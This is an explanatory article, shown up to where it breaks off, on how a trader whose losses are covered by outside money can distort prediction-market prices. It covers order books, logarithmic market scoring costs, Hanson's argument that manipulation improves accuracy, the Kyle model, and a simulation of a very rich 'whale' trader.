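# Manipulating a prediction market by subsidising one trader

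## What it means to subsidise one trader

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or whether a central bank will cut interest rates. Traders stake money on what they believe, and many people who never trade use the resulting prices as forecasts. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a public blockchain, rose from under 5 billion dollars in September 2025 to about 24 billion by April 2026, according to figures cited in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026).

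When outsiders take a market's price seriously, someone may pay to get the price they want. A subsidised trader is one whose losses are covered by money from outside the market for this purpose. The money may come from a campaign, a company, or the trader's own gains elsewhere. Such a trader can buy at prices that would ruin anyone trading for profit. Whether this lets the trader control the forecast depends on how prices form and how other traders respond.

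### Event contracts and their prices

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, here 1 dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Exchanges usually offer both Yes shares, which pay if the event happens, and No shares, which pay if it does not, so one of each is always worth exactly 1 dollar in total. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the common interpretation that a Yes share trading at 0.60 dollars suggests a 60% chance of the event.

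A trader who puts the chance of Yes at 70% expects a Yes share to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to gain 10 cents by buying it at 60. Someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain 10 cents by buying a No share at 40. In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) state the general rule that a trader who cares only about average profit buys when the price is below their own probability and sells when it is above. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until the money on the two sides balances. The resulting price is only roughly a probability, because traders differ in how much they can stake and how much risk they will take.

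### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. According to Polymarket's documentation, when one person offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No, the exchange takes the combined dollar and issues one share to each. If the highest offer to buy Yes is $0.34 and the lowest offer to sell it is $0.40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, $0.37, although traders may not be able to trade at that price. If the gap is wider than $0.10, it displays the last trade price instead.

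A trader who wants to move the displayed price can use these rules. Raising the best offer to buy from 0.34 to 0.39 lifts the displayed price to about 0.395 before any shares trade, although the bidder may then have to buy. When the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is wide, one tiny trade can set the displayed price.

Moving the price further means buying through the offers in the way. Depth is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount, and it can be much greater in one direction than the other. In an example order book on Kalshi's help pages, 5,010 Yes contracts are for sale at 0.74 and there are offers to buy 75,000 at 0.71. Pushing the price up by clearing the sellers at 0.74 would take about 3,700 dollars. Pushing it down by clearing the buyers at 0.71 would mean buying 75,000 No contracts at 0.29 for 21,750 dollars, nearly six times as much.

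An order book works badly when few people trade, because a willing buyer may find no seller. The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it by formula after each trade. On Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money, the program keeps separate reserves of Yes and No shares. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes how it handles a purchase of Yes shares. The program turns the buyer's money into equal numbers of new Yes and No shares and adds them to the reserves. It then gives the buyer enough Yes shares to return the product of the two reserves to its former value. The price of Yes is the No reserve divided by the total of both reserves, so it rises as Yes shares leave. With 1,000 shares in each reserve, a purchase of about 106 dollars yields about 201 Yes shares and moves the price from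 0.50 to 0.55.

Such a program can lose money, and whoever runs the market has to fund it. Economists also call that funding a subsidy, but it goes to anyone who brings information, whichever way they trade, while the money given to a subsidised trader is meant to support one particular price.

### The argument for trusting prices, and the step a subsidy removes

The usual argument for trusting prices does not require most traders to be well informed. A trader who is wrong overpays and, on average, loses money to someone better informed. The loser then has less to stake and the winner has more. Traders who stake more have more influence on the price, so influence gradually shifts to accurate traders. Under one betting strategy, the price equals the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, according to *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). Anyone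 who notices a remaining error in the price has a chance to profit from it.

Trading records fit this picture fairly well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examines anonymised trades on Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Traders who made more than 5,000 trades each together accounted for 79% of the volume and earned the highest returns. People who traded only once earned the lowest returns and put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris, who lost. The side taken by traders with more than 100 trades was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* summarises data on 1.7 million accounts and 13.7 billion dollars of trading between 2023 and 2025, which also point to an informed minority as the source of accuracy.

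As far as anyone can tell, the heavy traders in both sets of market records wanted profit, but people can also trade heavily for other reasons.

An outside subsidy stops a trader who loses money from losing influence over prices. The subsidised trader still overpays, and better-informed traders still profit by correcting the price, but the subsidised trader comes back the next day with as much money as before. That money keeps moving prices, even though the trader has no interest in being right. By contrast, a supporter who bets their savings on a favourite candidate bears the losses themselves, and the savings run out.

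*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) models the extreme case, a manipulator who wants only the highest possible final price and for whom profit or loss in the market is "immaterial". Actual sponsors presumably have budgets, so cost matters.

### Why anyone would pay for a price

Publicity is the oldest recorded motive. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians have often bet on themselves, hoping to raise their apparent chances. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) mentions a political party that openly asked its supporters to inflate its price to help it gain support. Fundraising is a related motive, since donors prefer candidates who look able to win. It is one suspected motive of a trader who bought Mitt Romney contracts heavily on the exchange Intrade in 2012.

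Other sponsors want to sway a decision. Choo and colleagues give the example of energy companies that expect legislators to watch share prices to judge which technology is best. A company might buy its own shares, accept the short-term loss and hope for a favourable law. Inside a firm, employees whose interests differ from the firm's could do the same to a market that forecasts sales of a new product. Huang and Shoham started from a smaller case, a market on how many citations a scientific paper will receive. An assistant professor who wrote the paper and is up for tenure would find a few hundred dollars of losses well worth it to improve the forecast.

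The Policy Analysis Market, a planned US market on geopolitical events, was cancelled in 2003 partly because critics feared that terrorists would trade to distract attention from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when attacks would happen.

The last motive is profit in another market. Chen and Pennock describe a model by Dimitrov and Sami in which Alice trades in a first market, Bob watches her and trades in a second, and Alice then trades in the second market too. Alice may distort the price in the first market to mislead Bob, then profit from his mistake in the second. Nobody sponsors her, but her gain in the second market covers her loss in the first. For the other traders in the first market, that gain is as much an outside subsidy as money from a campaign would be.

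These motives require very different amounts of effort. A trader who wants a newspaper to quote a price needs to hold the market there for perhaps an hour. Keeping donors hopeful through an autumn means holding the price for weeks while other people trade against it.

### Other ways to cheat

Several other abuses are also called manipulation, but they do different damage. One is changing the outcome, as in Chen and Pennock's example of a software developer who buys contracts on a product's delivery date and then works faster or slower so that they pay out. The resulting price may be accurate, because the developer has changed the delivery date. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study markets in which the people who decide the outcome can also trade on it.

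Tampering with settlement means distorting the measurement that decides who gets paid, without changing the event itself. After Polymarket launched a five-minute contract on the direction of Bitcoin in February 2026, Dai and colleagues found bursts of Bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds before settlement. They identified 821 accounts that took 8.2 million dollars in the affected rounds over two months, but they did so from the accounts' profits, not from direct evidence of intent. The pattern largely disappeared in August 2026, once Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price instead of a single reading.

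Insider trading is nearly the reverse of price manipulation. An insider uses private knowledge to take money from traders who lack it, and usually makes the price more accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule that the US derivatives regulator proposed in June 2026 lists manipulation, weak settlement rules and the use of inside information as separate grounds for finding a contract contrary to the public interest.

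Bluffing is harder to tell apart from subsidised trading. A bluffer pushes the price the wrong way to mislead others, then profits in the same market by trading against their mistakes. For a while, the price is as wrong as it would be with a subsidised trader. But the bluffer has to reverse the trade to profit, so the market's own rewards eventually pull the price back, whereas nothing in the market makes a subsidised trader reverse.

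### What a push costs

Automated market makers make the cost of a distortion easy to calculate, because they follow a published formula. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proposed the one that Chen and Pennock were describing three years later as the standard for prediction markets. The market always has a current probability. Anyone may replace it with a new one, on condition that they pay off the last person to report. A trader who moves the probability from p to r receives

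b ln(r / p) if the event happens, and

b ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it does not,

where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative amount is a loss. The liquidity parameter b, in dollars, sets how strongly the price resists trades. It also caps what the operator can lose: with two outcomes and a starting price of 0.50, the limit is b ln 2.

The same rule can take the form of a market in shares. If traders hold Y Yes shares and N No shares in total, the program keeps a running total

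C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and charges each buyer the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of Yes is e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)). To move the price from p up to r, a trader has to buy a number of shares equal to b times the change in the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a relation that *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) also uses. The purchase costs b ln((1 − p) / (1 − r)).

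If b is 1,000 dollars and the price is 0.50, a manipulator who wants to raise the price to 0.55 must spend 1,000 × ln(0.50 / 0.45), or about 105 dollars, which buys about 201 Yes shares. If the event happens, the shares pay about 201 dollars, a profit of about 95 dollars. If it does not, the manipulator loses the 105 dollars. If 0.50 was the right probability, the expected loss is half of 105 minus half of 95, or about 5 dollars.

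Larger pushes from the same starting point cost disproportionately more:

| New price | Money paid | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if 0.50 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 105 dollars | 201 | 5 dollars |
| 0.60 | 223 dollars | 405 | 20 dollars |
| 0.70 | 511 dollars | 847 | 87 dollars |
| 0.90 | 1,609 dollars | 2,197 | 511 dollars |

Doubling a small distortion roughly quadruples the expected loss. In general, the loss is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the matching identity for the operator's side of the trade.

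A single five-point push is therefore cheap. A correcting trader is someone who profits by trading against the distortion, which pushes the price back. Here, the correcting trader pays about 95 dollars for 201 No shares, which returns the price to 0.50. At even odds those shares are worth about 100 dollars, so the correcting trader expects to make about 5 dollars, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. The program has taken in 201 dollars from the two traders and owes 201 dollars whichever way the event turns out.

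The manipulator still owns the Yes shares, but the distortion has gone. Pushing the price back to 0.55 costs another 105 dollars and adds another 5 dollars of expected loss. After ten pushes, each one undone before the next, the manipulator has paid about 1,054 dollars for about 2,007 shares and expects to lose about 50 dollars. After a hundred, the manipulator has paid roughly 10,500 dollars and expects to lose roughly 500. One purchase is enough to move the price, but holding it there takes another purchase each time other traders push it back. The total cost therefore depends on how often they do, which the manipulator does not control.

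In an order book, the manipulator can hold the price at 0.55 by offering to buy every Yes share that traders will sell at that price. If each share is worth 0.50, sellers make an expected profit of 5 cents per share. Buying a million shares would tie up 550,000 dollars, and the manipulator would expect to lose 50,000 of it.

The sponsor therefore has to tie up many times the expected loss until settlement, and the actual result can differ widely from both amounts. If the event happens after those ten pushes, the manipulator makes a profit of about 950 dollars, so a trader who profits may still have accepted an expected loss to move the price.

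All of this assumes that other traders correct the price. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) states explicitly that correction requires informed traders who are willing to trade. If the other traders have no view of their own, or take the manipulator's purchase as news and revise their beliefs to match, the manipulator may need to spend only the first 105 dollars to hold the price until the contract settles.

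## The case that manipulation corrects itself

Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the logarithmic market scoring rule, expects other traders to treat a manipulator as an opportunity. In the Cato Podcast episode *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, the host asks him about a billionaire who bets heavily that a bill in Congress will fail, hoping that lawmakers will see the price and give up on it. Hanson answers that a speculative market "feeds on manipulation" as well as resisting it.

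Hanson divides traders into sheep and wolves. Sheep trade for reasons unrelated to information, like a worker who buys shares every payday to save for retirement. Wolves trade because they know something. Wolves make no money on average by trading with each other, since both sides are informed, so they look for sheep. A market with more sheep attracts more wolves, who bring what they know and work harder to find out more. Hanson counts a manipulator as a sheep, because the manipulator wants a certain price and has no information to support it.

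The more a sponsor spends on overpriced shares, the more there is for informed traders to win. Michael Giberson, in Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, describes the net effect as a subsidy to them. On this view, the sponsor's money has much the same effect as the money an operator puts into an automated market maker.

Hanson also compares prediction markets with news coverage and academic research, where sponsors already pay for work that favours their positions. A rival who notices the slant in that work usually has no direct way to profit from correcting it, but in a prediction market the rival can bet against a slanted price.

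### Before and after traders expect a manipulator

An obvious objection is that buying raises the price, whatever the buyer's motive, and Hanson agrees that it does. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had argued that coal and oil interests would happily lose money in a market on climate change if the price helped them defeat clean energy laws. Hanson's reply, *Rah Price Manipulators*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, separates two effects.

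Hanson distinguishes two effects of manipulation. The first, which he calls ex post, holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. If the other traders think a buyer may know something, and don't know how badly that buyer wants a high price, the purchase moves the price. The second, ex ante, averages over everything manipulators might want and everything other traders might know. Traders who think manipulators may be present expect to win bets against them, so they trade more and do more research. Hanson concludes that the possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average, even though an individual manipulator may sometimes succeed.

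He calls this a "reasonable presumption" and says it is not an absolute guarantee. It also offers less assurance to a legislator looking at one price before one vote, who cannot rely on an average the way someone who consults hundreds of prices can.

A reader of the post asked why the same mechanism would not cancel out an insider. Suppose outsiders' thorough research suggests 65% and an insider's private data suggests 64%. If a manipulator cannot push the price up to 66%, how does the insider bring it down to 64%? A short reply referred the reader back to the distinction between ex post and ex ante. A fuller answer from the underlying model is that the price moves by the same amount for both, because nobody can tell whose order it is.

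### The Hanson and Oprea model

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) puts the argument into mathematical form by adapting a model of financial markets that Albert Kyle published in 1985. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) describes the model's three kinds of participants: an insider who knows more than others about the final value, noise traders who trade at random, and market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of all orders. They know that some of it comes from the insider and some is random, and they set the price at their best estimate of the value given that total.

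Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator, who cares about trading profit but also has a target price. The penalty for missing the target grows with the square of the distance, so a miss of 10 cents is penalised four times as heavily as a miss of 5. The other traders do not know the target, only how likely various targets are.

The steps are easiest to follow with a single informed trader and a single round of trading. Let v be the contract's true value, p its price, T the manipulator's target and m the number of contracts the manipulator buys. The manipulator tries to maximise the average of

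m(v − p) − k(p − T)²

The first term is trading profit and the second is the penalty for missing the target. The number k measures how much the sponsor will pay for the price. The market makers start from an expected value, p₀, and set

p = p₀ + λ × (total orders − expected orders)

where λ is the number of cents by which one unexpected contract moves the price. A deep market has a small λ.

Suppose p₀ is 50 cents, k is 100 and λ is 0.005, so that 200 unexpected contracts move the price by 1 cent. Everyone knows that the manipulator's target, T, is 60 cents. The manipulator's best order is then 2k(T − p₀), or 2,000 contracts. The market makers can do the same calculation, so they subtract the 2,000 contracts they expect from the manipulator from the total and leave the price at 50 cents.

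If the manipulator did not trade, the market makers would see 2,000 fewer orders than they expected, take the shortfall for informed selling and cut the price to 40. The manipulator therefore has to keep buying just to hold the price at 50. If everyone knew that the target was 70, the manipulator would order 4,000 contracts, the market makers would subtract 4,000, and the price would again be 50. The expected target therefore has no effect on the price.

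Suppose that traders expect a target of 60 on average but are unsure of it, and that λ is still 0.005. A manipulator whose actual target is 70 buys about 2,667 contracts, and the unexpected 667 push the price to about 53.3. One whose target is 50 buys about 1,333, fewer than traders expected, so the price falls to about 46.7. These are Hanson's ex post effects. They average out to zero across many markets, and the unexpected part of the manipulator's trading looks to other traders like additional random orders.

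Random orders are what an informed trader needs in order to make money. Let σ be the standard deviation of the contract's value, a measure of how far it typically lies from p₀, and let S be the standard deviation of all the orders that carry no information. If the informed trader knows the value exactly, Kyle's model gives

λ = σ / 2S and expected profit = σS / 2

With σ at 10 cents and S at 1,000 contracts, the informed trader expects to make 50 dollars. If an unpredictable manipulator doubles S to 2,000, each order carries less information, so the market makers move the price half as far for each contract. The informed trader can then trade twice as much and expects to make 100 dollars. The extra informed trading exactly offsets the extra noise, so the manipulation has not yet changed the typical error in the price, which stays at about 7.1 cents.

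Any improvement has to come from research. Suppose the informed trader starts with no private information but can buy one of two studies, and nobody else sees which. A quick study costs 10 dollars and removes half of the uncertainty, measured as variance. A thorough one costs 50 dollars and reveals the exact value. The profits below are net of the study's cost and assume that the market makers correctly anticipate which study a sensible trader would buy.

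| Uninformative orders | Profit with quick study | Profit with thorough study | Typical price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator (S = 1,000) | 25 dollars | 21 dollars | 8.7 cents |
| Unpredictable manipulator (S = 2,000) | 40 dollars | 50 dollars | 7.1 cents |

The trader would buy the quick study if there were no manipulator, but the manipulator's presence makes the thorough one pay better, so the price becomes more accurate. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (2026) shows more generally that the informed trader's best level of precision rises with the amount of noise trading and falls with the cost of information.

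The calculation also limits the claim that manipulators help. When everyone knows exactly what a manipulator wants, the manipulator buys at a fair price on average and gives other traders no profit. Informed traders profit only when the target is uncertain, and that uncertainty improves the price only if there is more to learn and learning it is worth the expense.

### What the model needs

Hanson and Oprea (2004) circulated their first draft as *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, but the published title says only that a manipulator "can aid" accuracy. The softer wording fits because the result depends on several conditions, and a large, unexpected subsidy makes most of them less likely to hold.

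The most fragile assumption is that traders know roughly what the manipulator is likely to do. Huang and Shoham point out that both the average target and the spread of possible targets are common knowledge in the model. They say it is not very surprising that traders who know the average can cancel it out.

In the single-round example, if nobody suspects manipulation, the manipulator with a target of 60 buys about 667 contracts and lifts the price from 50 to 53.3, at an expected loss of about 22 dollars. A sponsor who cares ten times as much about the price buys about 1,667 contracts and lifts it to 58.3, at an expected loss of about 139 dollars. If the market makers had expected either of them, the price would have stayed at 50.

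Huang and Shoham find the same dependence in a market that uses a scoring rule like Hanson's, to which they say the 2009 result does not apply. In their model, a manipulator trades first and an honest trader follows. If the honest trader knows that the first trader is a manipulator, they ignore the trade. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator trades as if they had the best possible private news, and the honest trader believes them. If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator chooses at random which of several strong pieces of news to imitate having, since always claiming the best could reveal the manipulation.

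Correction also takes time. In Hanson's account, traders do research before they bet because they expect manipulators. If someone makes a surprise purchase an hour before a journalist quotes the price, traders have had no reason to do that research and have little time to catch up. More people notice and come to expect the buying when a sponsor continues it for weeks. Hanson's case is therefore strongest against persistent manipulators, provided that the correcting traders can afford to stay in the market.

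Correcting the price takes capital. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* describes the insider in Kyle's model as having "an infinite bank", and the 2004 draft assumes risk-neutral traders, who care only about average profit. In the earlier example, the manipulator holds the price at 0.55 by buying a million Yes shares worth 0.50 each. The traders on the other side have to put up 450,000 dollars to make an expected profit of 50,000, and half the time they lose all of it. Risk-neutral traders would accept that bet. A log-utility trader, who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, would stake only about 9% of their money at those odds, so such traders would need nearly 5 million dollars between them to absorb the purchase.

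Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) made an early objection of this kind, calling Hanson's theoretical argument unconvincing because real traders are averse to risk. The exchange TradeSports required traders to have cash on deposit for every order they submitted. This made the post's author less willing to leave orders standing when they had only a small chance of being filled, and those are the orders that would counter a sudden attack. The post also argued that a patient manipulator would find cheaper methods than a quick and conspicuous push.

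Hanson argues that the traders who correct a manipulated price don't each have to be rich, because many people can each take a small part of the bet. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that Hanson's papers cover manipulators whose rewards are about as large as the other traders' stakes, which would not be the case if markets decided government policy. Another commenter brought up the funds of a California public employees' union, and Hanson replied that speculators "collectively have far deeper pockets".

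That is surely true of the world's speculators, but only those willing to enter a particular small market before it closes matter. Past accuracy is only a partial guide here. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for that accuracy comes from markets with strict position limits, such as the 3,500 dollars that PredictIt allowed per market as of 2025. Under those limits, no single trader could use a very large subsidy.

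The correcting traders also have to be right. In Kyle's model the price moves towards whatever the insider believes, and *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* observes that this happens whether or not the belief is correct. If research can hardly settle a question, extra profit does little to improve accuracy. And if traders learn from the price, manipulating it can have a lasting effect, as Rasooly and Rozzi show in a model without Kyle's competitive pricing.

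Finally, Hanson himself allows that a more accurate price can do more damage. Terrorists might distort a market on attacks most heavily before the largest ones. The market could then be right more often about whether an attack was coming but still miss the attacks that mattered most. The economist Eric Zitzewitz made a broader objection in a reply to Giberson. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* lists that objection under its subtitle, "Accuracy Isn't Everything".

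### The 2006 laboratory experiment

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested whether people behave this way in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Volunteers traded an asset for money. Each trader had only part of the information about its value, so the price could be accurate only if trading combined those parts. In some markets, the experimenters paid a group of traders extra for higher prices, which gave those traders a reason to bid more than their information justified. The experimenters compared these markets with others in which nobody received such a payment.

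The manipulators made biased offers, but prices were no less accurate than in the markets without manipulators. The ordinary traders compensated by changing the threshold at which they would accept a trade. A high bid normally suggests that the bidder has good news, so the owner might keep the asset. When the bidder may simply be earning a bonus, the same bid is weaker evidence, and the owner can sell. In summarising the result, Dai and colleagues also say that the other traders anticipated the biased orders and discounted them.

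This result closely matches one half of the model, in which a bias that traders expect does not move the price. It gives less support to the other half, in which the prospect of extra profit leads traders to do more research and so makes prices more accurate. The experimenters gave out the information for free, so traders could not respond by doing more research, and accuracy stayed the same. Hanson says on the Cato Podcast that theory, laboratory experiments and field evidence all show manipulation making prices more accurate, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

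The manipulators also had limited funds. The experimenters paid them for high prices but did not cover unlimited losses, so a manipulator who ran out of cash could not keep bidding. Porter and other colleagues later gave manipulators far more to spend, and reported that single-minded, well-funded manipulators can destroy a market's ability to produce informative prices (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011).

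## The case that enough money can hold a price

Hanson's case assumes that the traders who correct the price never run out of money. Real traders have limited money and stake only some of it, so the price depends on how much money is bet on each view. A sponsor who spends enough can therefore keep the price wrong.

### An average weighted by money

In 2004 the economist Charles Manski asked what logical basis anyone had for reading a contract's price as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered with a model of log-utility traders. Suppose a trader has y dollars, believes the event has probability q, and can buy x Yes shares at price p. The trader ends up with y + x(1 − p) dollars if the event happens and y − xp if it does not. The purchase that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth is

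x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative x means buying No shares. Twice the wealth means twice the order, and so does twice the gap between belief and price.

The market settles at the price where Yes orders match No orders, so that all the x's add up to zero. Everyone faces the same p(1 − p), so it drops out of the sum and leaves

p = (y₁q₁ + y₂q₂ + …) / (y₁ + y₂ + …)

This is the wealth-weighted price, the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by each trader's money. If Ann has 600 dollars and believes the probability of Yes is 0.70, and Bob has 400 dollars and believes it is 0.20, the price is 0.50. At that price, Ann spends 240 dollars on 480 Yes shares, and Bob spends 240 dollars on 480 No shares.

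The price exactly equals the average of traders' beliefs only under log utility, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that other common degrees of risk aversion give nearly the same price. When beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average.

If the event happens, Ann has 840 dollars and Bob has 160. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, shows that this change in wealth follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. Each trader's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. A forecaster who gave Ann's theory a 60% chance of being right and Bob's 40% would multiply those probabilities by the same ratios and end up at 84% and 16%. Each trader's share of the wealth is equivalent to the forecaster's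 prior, the confidence placed in each theory before seeing the evidence.

Suppose a sponsor wants Bob to keep his old influence. The sponsor has to give him 400 dollars, which brings him to 560 dollars, or 40% of the money. Returning only the 240 dollars he lost would leave him with 32%, because Ann has become richer. With the full 400 dollars, the price on the next question is what it would have been if the first had never been settled. Topping up a losing trader in this way undoes the market's update on the first result, and the same is true if the trader is a program whose operator refills its account.

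### What it costs to hold a distortion

A subsidised trader need not believe anything. What matters is the belief their bets imitate, and someone who stakes everything on Yes trades like a person certain that the event will happen. Let the other traders have total wealth W and a shared belief q, which is correct, and let the subsidised trader stake M dollars on Yes. The price is then the average of W dollars at belief q and M dollars at belief 1:

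p = (Wq + M) / (W + M)

so holding the price at p takes

M = W(p − q) / (1 − p)

That money buys M/p shares, each worth q on average, and the expected loss is

M(p − q) / p = W(p − q)² / (p(1 − p))

If the other traders have total wealth W of 1 million dollars and correctly believe that Yes has a probability q of 0.30, the sponsor needs to stake 400,000 dollars on Yes to hold the price at 0.50. The other traders stake 40% of their wealth, also 400,000 dollars, on No and stop there because they consider any further risk too great. The sponsor loses the whole stake 70% of the time and doubles it 30% of the time, for an average loss of 160,000 dollars.

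Holding the price at 0.35, five cents too high, takes about 77,000 dollars and has an expected loss of about 11,000. That loss is about a fifteenth of the loss from a 20-cent distortion, because log-utility traders risk only 14% of their wealth on a five-cent error. Pushing the price down by five cents instead, to 0.25, would tie up more money, 200,000 dollars, because No shares cost 75 cents each, but the expected loss would be similar at about 13,000.

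The cost of distorting a price depends on how cautious the other traders are. Manski's analysis assumed risk-neutral traders, who stake everything they have whenever the price differs from their belief. Holding a price against them takes Wp / (1 − p), where W is their combined wealth and p is the price. This amount does not approach zero as the distortion does.

| Price held (0.30 is right) | Stake, cautious (log-utility) traders | Expected loss | Stake, risk-neutral traders | Expected loss |
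|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 14,000 dollars | 500 dollars | 449,000 dollars | 14,000 dollars |
| 0.35 | 77,000 dollars | 11,000 dollars | 538,000 dollars | 77,000 dollars |
| 0.50 | 400,000 dollars | 160,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars | 400,000 dollars |
| 0.70 | 1,333,000 dollars | 762,000 dollars | 2,333,000 dollars | 1,333,000 dollars |

A one-cent distortion costs about thirty times as much when the other traders are risk-neutral. This difference explains much of the disagreement with Hanson, whose model has risk-neutral traders. The risk-neutral figures exaggerate the resistance because they assume everyone agrees on exactly 0.30. If beliefs vary, a manipulator who wants to move the price slightly has to outweigh only the traders whose beliefs are close to it.

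The sponsor's task is easier if the other traders learn from the price. Many gamblers bet a fixed fraction of what the log-utility formula recommends, usually out of caution. Beygelzimer and her co-authors show that betting a fraction λ of that amount is equivalent to betting the full amount on a belief that gives weight λ to one's own view and 1 − λ to the market price. λW therefore replaces W in the formulas above. If the other traders give their own judgement a weight of one fifth and the price four fifths, the sponsor can hold the price at 0.50 with 80,000 dollars, at an average loss of 32,000.

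Traders have good reason to be this modest. In an online forecasting contest called ProbabilitySports, a plain average of all the entries did better than 99.7% of participants. But deferring to the price is sensible only while it reflects the crowd's view. When a sponsor is holding the price, a trader who defers to it leaves more of the correction to others.

### Many questions in a row

A sponsor with enough money can hold the price on a single question, but over many questions the money it loses accumulates in the accounts of the people trading against it.

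Suppose that an exchange runs a series of independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.30, and that the sponsor holds every price at 0.50. The correcting traders' wealth is multiplied by 0.6 when the event happens and by 1.4 when it does not. The average change in the logarithm of their wealth is

0.3 ln(0.6) + 0.7 ln(1.4) ≈ 0.082

per question. If they reinvest everything, their wealth typically doubles in about eight questions, since ln 2 / 0.082 is 8.4. The sponsor's stake has to double with it. After fifty questions, the stake needed to hold 0.50 has typically grown from 400,000 dollars to about 24 million.

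A sponsor who stakes 400,000 dollars each time has less effect on the price as the correcting traders' funds grow. The stake holds the price at about 0.42 when those traders have 2 million dollars, but at about 0.36 when they have 4 million. To keep the price at the same level, the sponsor would have to keep increasing the stake.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* gives a more general guarantee. It measures a forecast's error by log loss, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Over any series of questions, even one chosen by an adversary, the market's total log loss exceeds that of its best trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the money. If correcting traders start with 1 million of 1.4 million dollars, the excess is at most 0.34, about the average total excess from holding four questions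 at 0.50.

The proof assumes that money only changes hands within the market, and a subsidy breaks that assumption. With outside money, the limit on cumulative damage becomes the natural logarithm of the ratio of all the money ever put in to the correcting traders' initial wealth. Each further unit of damage therefore requires the total put in to be about 2.7 times as large.

This protection is weak when the distortion is small. When the price is held at 0.35, the correcting traders' wealth takes about 120 questions to double, so the sponsor's costs hardly rise. Bad luck can also weaken the correcting traders. When the price is held at 0.50, about one time in five they have lost at least half their money after eight questions, even though they were right about the odds throughout.

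Deferring to the price also slows the process. Traders who give their own view a weight of one fifth need about 24 questions to double their money at a held price of 0.50. Kets, Pennock and colleagues found in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that when people bet only a small part of their wealth each time, traders with inaccurate beliefs can survive indefinitely without any sponsor. Their survival can make the price more accurate. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.60 and the two traders believed 0.30 and 0.80. With full log-utility betting, the second trader eventually took all the money and the price went to 0.80. With very small bets, both survived and the price averaged 0.60. Traders who grow rich by correcting a manipulator may therefore still be inaccurate, since they only need to be less wrong than the other traders in the market.

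The larger difficulty is that many sponsors care about only one question. Wealth moves from losers to winners mainly when a contract settles, so the growing cost of the subsidy deters someone who wants to distort a long series of forecasts, such as a company's monthly sales figures. But a campaign that wants its candidate to look strong in October gets that benefit before the contract settles in November.

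### A simulated market with one very rich trader

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, a January 2026 paper by Bridget Smart, Ebba Mark, Anne Bastian and Josefina Waugh, simulates an election market. A hundred traders start with between 100 and 1,000 dollars each. In each of a hundred rounds, every trader receives a noisy signal of the true state of the race, revises their valuation of the contract and places an order that suits their budget and tolerance for risk. The price then moves with the balance of orders.

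The researchers added a "whale" to this market, meaning a trader with far more money than the others. The whale values the contract at 0.60, ten cents above its expected true value, and never changes this valuation. The researchers raised the whale's share of all the money in steps of ten percentage points and ran the market a hundred times at each step.

They also derived a formula for the distortion once the price has settled:

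distortion = whale's share of the money × (whale's valuation − true value)

This is the wealth-weighted price in another form. In the earlier example, the sponsor who holds the price at $0.50 has $400,000 of the total $1.4 million, or 29%, and trades as if a contract worth $0.30 were worth $1. The distortion is 29% of that 70-cent difference, or 20 cents.

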